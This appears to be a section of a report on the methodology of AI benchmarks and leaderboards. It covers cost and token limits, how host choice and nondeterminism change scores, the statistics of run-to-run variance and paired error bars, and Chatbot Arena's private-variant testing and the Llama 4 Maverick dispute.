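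A reader can compare open-weight and proprietary models by drawing a separate frontier for each group. The vertical distance between the frontiers is the difference in score at the same cost, and the horizontal distance is the difference in cost for the same score. If one frontier is higher at every cost, that group leads whatever the budget. If the frontiers cross, the leader depends on the budget, so any claim that one group leads needs to state the budget.

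Small differences on these plots warrant as much caution as small differences in a ranking. A model can reach the frontier through luck on one run or because its host recently cut prices. For an open-weight model, a horizontal bar showing the range of prices across hosts would be more accurate than a point.

### The limits Epoch AI sets

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows each model 2 million uncached tokens per task, including reasoning tokens, and 20 million reads of cached tokens. After each step, Epoch's own harness shows the model how much of the budget remains and checks both limits. A model that has exceeded either limit must submit its work as it stands.

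Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. So the limits prevent runaway costs but don't equalize token use, and each model scores close to its maximum at the chosen effort. Limits this high are fair to models that write at length, but the evaluator still has to report how many tokens each model used. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI changed its token limits, harness and test environments in February 2026. It reran key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

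### ARC Prize's leaderboard and its open competition

ARC Prize runs two kinds of test with very different budgets. For its Verified leaderboard, it tests commercial and open models itself, often at several reasoning levels. If an open model's developer doesn't offer an API, ARC Prize uses another public host. Its policy caps each run at $10,000, and according to the leaderboard's notes, only systems that cost less than that are listed.

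ARC Prize hasn't kept to the cap. The Astra runs at medium to maximum effort cost between $17,332 and $48,090, and the foundation published them as the best results so far. Enforcing the cap would have excluded the strongest model of the time. But a cap with unexplained exceptions is unfair to anyone who designed a system to stay under it, so ARC Prize should either raise the limit or mark these results as over budget.

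The foundation's annual competition limits entrants' hardware and time. ARC Prize explains that their programs run without internet access, which rules out proprietary models accessed through an API. Prizewinners must also publish their code. In 2026, entrants had four Nvidia L4 chips for 12 hours on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, and one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one team's system, gives the same ARC-AGI-2 limits for 240 tasks, an average of three minutes each.

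Under limits this tight, scores depend on engineering as well as model quality. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes fitting an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters onto this hardware by removing some of its parts and storing most of the rest at three bits per parameter. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3.

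*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the competition's top ARC-AGI-2 score for 2025 as 24%, at $0.20 per task. A year later, the winning score was 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the same benchmark, which makes the gap between open and proprietary systems appear to be less than 5 points.

However, the two figures come from different sets of hidden tasks, and the competition's winners built their systems for this one benchmark. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 78.1% when ARC Prize tested it without a purpose-built system. The competition's result is good evidence of what a skilled team can get from open models on a small, fixed budget. For someone choosing a general-purpose model, it is fairer to compare GPT-6.2's score with the 78.1%, taking into account what each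 run cost.

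## Rerunning an entry when models, hosts and chance vary

Repeating a published test usually gives a different score, even with the same questions, prompt, harness and compute budget. The company may have changed what it serves under the model's name, a different host may run the same weights differently, or the scores may differ by chance.

### Proprietary models that change under the same name

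Companies often sell a proprietary model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one version, while a general name, such as gpt-4o, refers to whichever version the company currently recommends. In October 2024 OpenAI switched gpt-4o from the May version to the August version, so an evaluator who used the general name in both September and November tested two different models.

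Two versions of the same model can differ a great deal. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version reasoned step by step less often when the prompt asked for it. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%. But the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the test didn't strip out, so this drop is poor evidence that the code got worse.

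A dated name specifies the model but not the servers and software that run it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers that August and September. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a longer context window. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside evaluator testing Sonnet 4 on 31 August would have seen the usual name and had no way to know about the fault.

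Once a provider retires a proprietary model, evaluators can no longer rerun its entry. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and removed it from the API in July, less than five months later.

### Open-weight models on different hosts

A downloaded model file doesn't change, but whoever runs it still has to choose, among other things, the numerical precision (how many bits to use for each number), the inference software that does the calculations, the chat template, and the parser that picks tool calls out of the model's text. Hosting companies make these choices differently.

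Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, began testing hosts after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It measures how many of a host's tool calls have the required form, and whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's API. The second measure, trigger similarity, is

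2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made.

Moonshot's own API doesn't always give the same results. When Moonshot reran the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 on it, similarity between runs averaged 84% and never fell below 82.7%, so the company treats anything above 80% as normal. The table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025.

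| Host of Kimi K2 (September version) | Tool calls in 4,000 requests | Calls in the required form | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | 84% on average, against itself |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

On Together, the model called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of the calls were malformed. On Nebius, it called tools only half as often as on Moonshot's API. But a host's result for one model is a poor guide to its result for another. In tests dated the same day, all of DeepInfra's tool calls for this model had the right form, but only 87% of its calls for Kimi K2 Thinking did.

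Moonshot competes with these hosts, and its test gives higher scores to hosts that behave more like its own product. But it publishes the test program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its result can check much of the testing.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains where such differences come from. vLLM is a widely used, open inference program. On the first attempt, Kimi K2 running on vLLM made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The investigation found three faults, none of them in the weights:

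- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation in plain text instead of replying.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it to a format that the chat template couldn't handle, which put stray code into the prompt.
- The parser threw away tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format.

After Moonshot corrected the chat template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 and trigger similarity reached 83.6%, about the same as between two runs of Moonshot's own API. But 318 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer that restricts the model to the tools in the request, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. So even with identical weights, vLLM would not have reproduced the results of Moonshot's API.

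In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI traces many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong settings for temperature and similar controls. Its API now enforces the correct values in thinking mode. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts.

Tool calls are easy to break, so the choice of host might matter less on other tests than Moonshot's figures suggest. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a broader comparison, the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which covers tool calls, hard reasoning questions and questions about long documents. It runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference and gives each host's score as a percentage of the reference score. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calls, against 37% for the reference. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 limited answer length so tightly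 that the model ran out of room while reasoning, and the hosts with the tightest limits scored at most half as well as the reference on the reasoning questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference.

The typical host is much better than the worst one. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put 10 of 15 hosts between 97% and 104% of the reference, with Together AI at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. Price did not predict accuracy. CoreWeave, the cheapest host per task, scored 100%, and Cerebras, the most expensive, scored 92%.

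Hosts also change over time. Willison reproduced an Artificial Analysis chart from August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, showing the model's scores on a mathematics competition. Six hosts, including Together AI, had a median score of 93.3%. Amazon had 83.3%, Microsoft Azure 80.0%, and the lowest host 36.7%. A year later, Amazon and Azure were at 104% and 97% of the reference, and Together AI was near the bottom. The tests were different, so the questions may explain part of the change, but a result still needs a date as well as a host's name.

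Published weights alone do not determine the system that an evaluator tests. Most of these faults lower the score, and they mainly affect open-weight models, because the developer of a proprietary model usually controls how it runs. A leaderboard that chooses hosts carelessly will therefore tend to make open-weight models look further behind than they are. But the faults are much easier to find when the weights are open. Artificial Analysis could build its own reference for gpt-oss-120b, while nobody outside Anthropic could have built one for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025.

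### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Most services don't return the same text every time for the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where the output should be identical because the model always picks the most probable next token.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A much smaller error can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses.

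A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, argues that it is therefore mostly wrong to blame the changing order on these chips, as people often do because the chips do many calculations at once and may finish them in any sequence.

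To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The rounding in one customer's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines asked the open-weight Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the server, and in a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

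Other inference software has adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of SGLang with 50 trials each. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always produced just one. An evaluator with suitable hardware can therefore get identical reruns, as long as the chips and software versions stay the same. Someone using a company's API can't do this unless the company offers such a mode.

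Identical reruns help find bugs, but they don't make a score a better estimate of ability. If a model solves a task because of a lucky choice of words, a deterministic rerun will repeat that choice. Evaluators need several runs whose outputs can vary to estimate how well the system usually does.

### How far reruns of an agent spread

An agent takes many steps, so a small difference early on can affect everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, each at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developer recommends. They ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the set-up, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst.

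Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same Django task, both at temperature zero, began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

At temperature zero, runs diverged later, but scores were no steadier. It could also lower scores. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero for repeatability would have lowered the model's score by 11 points without making it repeatable. Devstral 2 scored about the same at both settings, with 63.5% and 63.8%.

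The figure of 2.2 to 6.0 points is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten runs, so it is larger than the typical difference between two runs. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two runs picked at random would differ by about 1.7 points on average. That still makes a 2-point lead from one run each very weak evidence.

An older result looks much steadier. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding harness, reports six runs of GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The scores lay between 17.33% and 18.67%, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. But the totals hide many changes on individual tasks. The share of tasks on which two runs disagree is

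2 × (pass@2 − pass@1) = 2 × (23.89% − 17.94%) = 11.9%,

or about 36 of the 300. If tasks change independently, that much disagreement normally gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, close to what Bjarnason and colleagues found. The six totals were probably closer together than usual by luck.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and the strongest frontier models' scores may vary less between runs on this benchmark. Chance matters most on tasks that a system solves about half the time. If a system averages 95% on 500 independent tasks, the standard deviation of its score across runs can't exceed 1 point, because it solves most tasks in nearly every run.

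The standard deviation σ also determines how many runs an evaluator needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two systems, at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

runs. With σ at 1.5, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate 2 runs for a 5-point difference, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per system, which few evaluators can afford.

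Another way to spend the money is to repeat fewer tasks more often. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) runs a single task 52 times for each pairing of agent and model, and measures the quality of the finished work instead of only pass or fail. This shows in detail how much one system's work varies, but one task isn't enough to rank systems.

### Whether a 2-point lead supports a ranking

Suppose system A solves 80% of 500 tasks and system B solves 78%, in one run each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The question is then whether A would still lead on a different sample of 500.

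For a system that solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error, which measures how far the score would typically move with another sample, is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 1.79 points for A and 1.85 for B. If A and B had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.79² + 1.85²) = 2.6 points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so A's lead would be somewhere between −3 and +7 points.

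But both systems attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing them task by task.

| Tasks out of 500 | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved | 365 | 35 |
| A failed | 25 | 75 |

The 440 tasks on which A and B had the same result contribute nothing to the difference. If A alone solved b tasks and B alone solved c, the standard error of the difference is

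√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 0.2) / 500 = 1.5 points.

Pairing narrows the interval to between −1 and +5 points without requiring more runs. The interval still includes zero, so neither calculation supports ranking A above B. Tossing a coin for each of the 60 disputed tasks would produce a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 about one time in four. A split of 39 to 21, which is a lead of 3.6 points, would have been convincing.

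Repeating the runs helps only up to a point. With K runs of each system, the squared standard error becomes

(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n.

The first term reflects how A's true advantage varies from task to task, and the second reflects luck on each attempt. If each accounted for half of the variance in this example, five runs per system would lower the standard error from 1.5 to 1.2 points, and even unlimited runs would lower it only to 1.1. A 2-point lead would still be slightly too small to confirm. With one run per system and the same rate of disagreement, confirming the lead would take about 1,150 tasks.

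The figure of nine runs from Bjarnason and colleagues is consistent with this because it applies only to which system does better on these particular 500 tasks. A leaderboard's readers mostly want to know which will do better on their own tasks, and for that the choice of benchmark tasks matters as well as chance variation between runs.

Even the paired interval can be too narrow, because its formula assumes that tasks are independent. SWE-bench Verified draws all 500 of its tasks from twelve projects, so a model that handles Django code well may do well on every Django task. Miller recommends grouping related questions when calculating the standard error, and found that doing so more than tripled it on some popular benchmarks. On a long leaderboard, some systems will also appear to differ by chance. Among 20 equally good systems there are 190 pairs, and at the 95% level about nine or ten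 would show a difference.

These calculations don't account for a redirected model name or a faulty host. Either problem can affect a whole run without widening the interval around its score.

### A procedure for rerunning an entry

Rerunning an entry depends on records that many researchers don't keep. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) examined 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025, checking the repositories by hand for missing scripts, unstated software versions, missing temperature settings and similar gaps. Practice had improved modestly in recent years, but problems with versions, software environments and documentation persisted. Some conferences award badges to papers that share their materials, but the study found that a badge often confirms only that the materials exist, not that they run. The study covers research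 papers, not leaderboard entries, but rerunning either requires much the same information.

An evaluator who wants others to be able to check a result can work through these steps:

1. Fix the model version. For a proprietary model, use the dated name and save the date of the run, the model name that the API returns and any backend fingerprint. For an open-weight model, record the exact revision of the download, since Moonshot's repair changed Kimi's chat template while the weights stayed the same.

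2. Name the host, the precision and the inference software. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* is a good model. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it lists the chips, the exact build of vLLM, the precision of each part of the model, the revision of the weights and the launch settings. For Muse Spark Open, it also names a repair to the tool-call parser that Artificial Analysis had to apply.

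3. Check the service before and after the main test. An open-weight host can be compared with a reference on the evaluator's own hardware, although this takes effort: Moonshot's full set of checks runs for about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. For a proprietary model, the evaluator can put the same small set of questions to the API at the beginning and end, and investigate any change larger than reruns normally produce.

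4. Save every output, along with the agent's full log. Once a company retires a model, these are all that remains to check.

5. Choose the number of runs in advance and publish their average, since the best of several runs overstates what the system usually does. The right number depends on the purpose. Artificial Analysis repeats its test of 25 long-document questions 25 times, which suits a check on whether two hosts serve the same model. To rank different models, an evaluator should usually spend the money on more tasks first.

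6. Compare systems on the same tasks. Average each system's results on every task, take the difference task by task, and publish the average difference with its 95% interval. If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't established which system is better, and the leaderboard should give the two a shared rank.

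## Private testing, selective submission and unequal access

A company can get a misleadingly high score within a test's rules by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Ordinary error bars don't account for this because they are calculated as if the published test were the only one. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a leaderboard that opened in May 2023 and ranks models by people's votes.

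### How Arena turns votes into ratings

An Arena user types a prompt and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and Arena then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

Arena doesn't rank models by their share of wins, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every model a rating R. The probability that model A beats model B is

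P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its battles against the lower-rated model, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. Arena chooses the ratings that make the votes it has collected most probable. The ratings of two models can be compared even if the models have never been paired in a battle, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

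Battles also give developers data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) explains that a company serving its own model to Arena receives every prompt users send to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers has to use public data or ask Arena for records of up to 20% of its model's battles. The prompts show what Arena's users ask, and companies can train on them. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. When the AI company Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

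### What Singh and colleagues found

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles with the leaderboard's history from January 2024 to April 2025, which covered 243 models from 42 providers. Arena's public data leave out private variants, the unreleased versions that developers test without a public score. To find these, the team ran about 5,900 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted each model to identify its developer.

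"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta had 27 private model variants on Arena's main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7, while academic labs had none. These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who trained them, which can be wrong. Most of the research team worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear in too few battles.

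The team estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, which the team calls open-source, received 8.9%. The team bases that label on licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, so the models' training data may not be public.

Comparing two companies with 83 models overstates the imbalance, because OpenAI and Google each had many models on the leaderboard. If the remaining 119 models were all proprietary, they received an average of about 0.52% of the data each, compared with 0.36% for the open-weight models. But a company can train on the data from all its models, so OpenAI and Google still had a large advantage.

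Some of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and an unreleased Google model each appeared in about 34% of the battles the team sampled. The highest share for Allen AI, the nonprofit that develops the Olmo models, was 3.4%. These peaks don't reliably show the usual gap, because they come from samples of 100 to 175 battles and GPT-4.5 reached its peak the day after its release.

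To estimate how much the data helps, the team trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and had GPT-4o judge its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
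| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain that the paper's abstract reports. Because MMLU scores fell slightly, the extra data seems to have made the model better at Arena-style prompts rather than more capable in general. Some prompts also repeat exactly, as 7.3% of those that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. But the experiment used GPT-4o's preferences in place of human votes, so it can't show how many rating points the data would add on Arena itself.

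Arena had officially retired 47 of the 243 models, but the team found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles. Because these groups total more than 243, they must overlap, and between 158 and 196 models had dropped out without a public listing. The share that had almost stopped appearing was 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for the others, a fairly modest difference.

A removed model keeps a rating based on the prompts users sent while it was available, but the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but was removed early may be rated too low. In a simulation with four invented models, removing one halfway through changed the rankings of the others as well. The simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking, but not how much they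 distorted Arena's.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's private testing ended in a public dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta announced in April 2025 along with a high Arena ranking. The ranked entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the model that people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules.

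Private testing makes it easier both to choose the best of several variants and to rank a model that nobody can download, but these are separate problems. The Llama 4 case also complicates the idea that Arena favoured proprietary models, because Llama 4 was open-weight. So was Gemma 3, which Google released after its own private tests. Private testing mainly helped companies with the staff and money to produce many variants, whether or not they released the weights.

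### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and chance affects each score independently. Some variants will score above their true ability and others below it. The highest score will, on average, be about two standard deviations too high.

The effect is smaller when the variants' luck is correlated, as it often is on a fixed set of questions, because versions of the same model get many of the same questions right. Each score then includes some luck that all the variants share and some of its own. Picking the winner selects only for a variant's own luck. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the standard deviation of that luck is √(1 − ρ) times that of the total luck. With ρ at 0.56, this factor is 0.66, so the top score among 27 variants is about 0.66 × 2.0 = 1.3 standard deviations too high.

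On Arena, each variant gets its own votes, so independence is a reasonable assumption. Singh and colleagues put the standard error of a rating at about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

| Equally good variants tested | Excess if independent (standard deviations) | Excess if correlated at 0.56 (standard deviations) | Excess on Arena after 3,000 votes each (points) |
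|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.02 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.49 | 14 |

Real variants are rarely equally good. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an example from Singh and colleagues, the highest-scoring of 27 will be about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect a real difference. The other 4 are luck, and only those would disappear with more votes.

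### Arena's reply

Much of Singh and colleagues' dispute with Arena is over whether those 38 points are a distortion. Arena replied that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying it is "a positive thing" if private testing helps models match people's preferences.

This defence works well for the winner's rating but less well for the ranking. A rival that submits one version, without knowing which of its versions Arena's users would prefer, is at a disadvantage even if its models are just as good on average. And the 38 points measure success with Arena's voters, which may not carry over to other uses.

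Arena also objected to the size of the simulated gain, which Singh and colleagues put at about 100 points. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation merely drew random numbers around 1,200, so the result depended on how widely the researchers chose to spread them. Arena is right. An appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, while the main text still gives about 100 points from 10. The first result implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants and the second about 65, and neither standard deviation comes from real variants.

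Arena simulated 50 identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes. For the same case, the revised paper gives 17.7 points, using a formula that overestimates the gain when there are few variants, and the table above gives 14. So the two sides nearly agree on how many points luck adds, but Arena's figure doesn't apply to variants that really differ.

Cohere had also tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 to 27 points each way, overlapped. Chance can therefore explain the gap, but the experiment was meant to show that a company can keep whichever copy scores higher by chance. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

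Several other points concerned how Arena treats developers:

- **The share of open models.** Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave its own count of 40.9% for all open models. The revised paper's shares for open-weight and permissively licensed models add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains.
- **Preferential access.** Arena said any developer could test as many variants as its system could handle, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. At least some of these were part of Cohere's experiments for the study.
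- **An unstated policy.** Arena had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the rules had not made this clear.
- **The 112% gain.** Arena objected that this came from ArenaHard and an AI judge, not from Arena's voters. That is correct, and the paper's abstract also attributes the gain to ArenaHard.
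- **Unequal sampling.** Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, and said it does this to give users a better experience.

Arena did not dispute the 27 variants or the 205 inactive models. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still includes the count of 27 and the estimated data shares, but no longer names the companies.

### What Arena has changed

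Arena soon kept its promise about private variants. A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly lets every developer test more than one. It also committed Arena to listing retired models publicly from 15 June 2025 and releasing all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep the list of retired models but mention releasing only "a fraction of the data".

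In its 2025 reply, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 more votes. The current rule covers every model that its developer tested anonymously before release, but it requires "enough fresh votes" instead of a fixed number. A developer that wants a model on the leaderboard before its public release must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the one listed. In a direct response to the Maverick case, Arena removes the entry if the two versions differ.

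Arena still lets developers test unreleased models privately, with no fixed limit on the number of variants. It gives the results only to the developer and shares the conversations to help the developer improve its models. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, but Arena won't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

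Sampling also remains unequal. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* mentions extra battles for new and leading models, and the current version allows unspecified adjustments for "overall user experience". Arena reweights the votes so that models don't gain or lose rating points from appearing more often, but this can't equalize the amount of data that developers receive.

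### When nobody knows how many variants there were

Arena knows how many private variants each developer has tested on its site. But when a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can test variants on its own computers without the leaderboard's operator knowing. This was true even of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which published every submission permanently but used questions and software that anyone could download.

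Readers can't work out how many models a company tested from the published scores, because they see only one score for the company's model and one for a rival's. A 2-point lead could come from one good model or from the luckiest of 50 ordinary ones. If the 50 were almost identical, testing them all would have added hardly any luck, so the published score would be about the same as if the company had tested only one.

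Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its leaderboard lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how closely the variants' scores correlate. The paper's sensitivity curve shows the largest acceptable number of variants for each assumed minimum correlation. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead is still convincing with up to 17 hidden variants, provided that every pair correlates at 0.56 or more. The curve doesn't show how many variants the company actually tested.

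In the cases that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants call for the same caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the assumed correlation. Measuring the correlation on public models doesn't give a single value to assume. In one group of fine-tuned Qwen models, the correlation was 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the overall score, because the smaller of the score's two tests caused 91% of its random variation. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as the unit that varies by chance, the correlation for the overall score rose to 0.92.

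They then checked 394 claims from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model was better than the next-ranked one from another developer. Even without any allowance for hidden variants, 391 lacked statistical support. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, when about 1.64 is needed. Private selection was therefore a secondary problem for most of these claims, because the leads were too small to begin with. Small leads are unsurprising with so many models packed closely together, and the result doesn't mean that the model in first place was no better than the one in 200th.

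Hidden variants matter most for the few leads large enough to pass the ordinary test. The claim for first place passed it, but with 27 hidden variants the claim would hold only if every pair of variants correlated at 0.69 or more. That minimum rises to 0.85 after allowing for the effect of selection on other estimates in the calculation. One claim near the top of the leaderboard's second version still held after every adjustment at a correlation of 0.56.

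The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants in advance. A developer that studies each result before building the next variant can gain more than the curve allows for, and companies would most likely use repeated private tests this way.

### Weighing the remedies

Singh and colleagues suggest limiting how many private variants a company can test at a time, for example to three. Testing three equally good variants instead of 27 reduces the excess from 2.0 standard deviations to 0.85 and also limits how much data a company can collect. But a company could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three and learn from each round. The cap would therefore have to cover all the variants tested before a release, as the paper proposes elsewhere.

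They also want Arena to publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it. Readers could then see that a winner was the best of 27 and discount its lead. Developers may object to revealing unreleased work, and Arena has a commercial reason to listen because it earns money by selling evaluations to them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the scores under code names, along with the total number of variants, once the company releases a model. This would be more useful than a cap because companies could still experiment freely and readers could see how much selection took place. The compromise can't work on benchmarks that developers can run privately, where the operator has to rely on their word. Yang and Chen suggest asking for the number of variants and a record of when the developer finalized the set.

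Arena could remove the luck from a winner's rating without anyone's cooperation by counting only votes cast after the model's release. Adding new votes to the old ones would be much slower. In the example of 27 equally good variants, the winner's 13-point excess after 3,000 votes would still be about 6 points after another 3,000. Discarding the old votes would remove the excess at once, but the margin of error would be wider for a few weeks. Arena has already done something similar. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

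Sampling all models equally would share the data more fairly, but it would use many votes on old models whose ratings are already precise. Singh and colleagues prefer a rule that Arena's own researchers once proposed, which chooses the pairs of models where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. Under this rule, a new model from a small lab would get as many early battles as one from Google. A company with ten models would still collect more data than a company with one, so Arena would also need to limit private variants.

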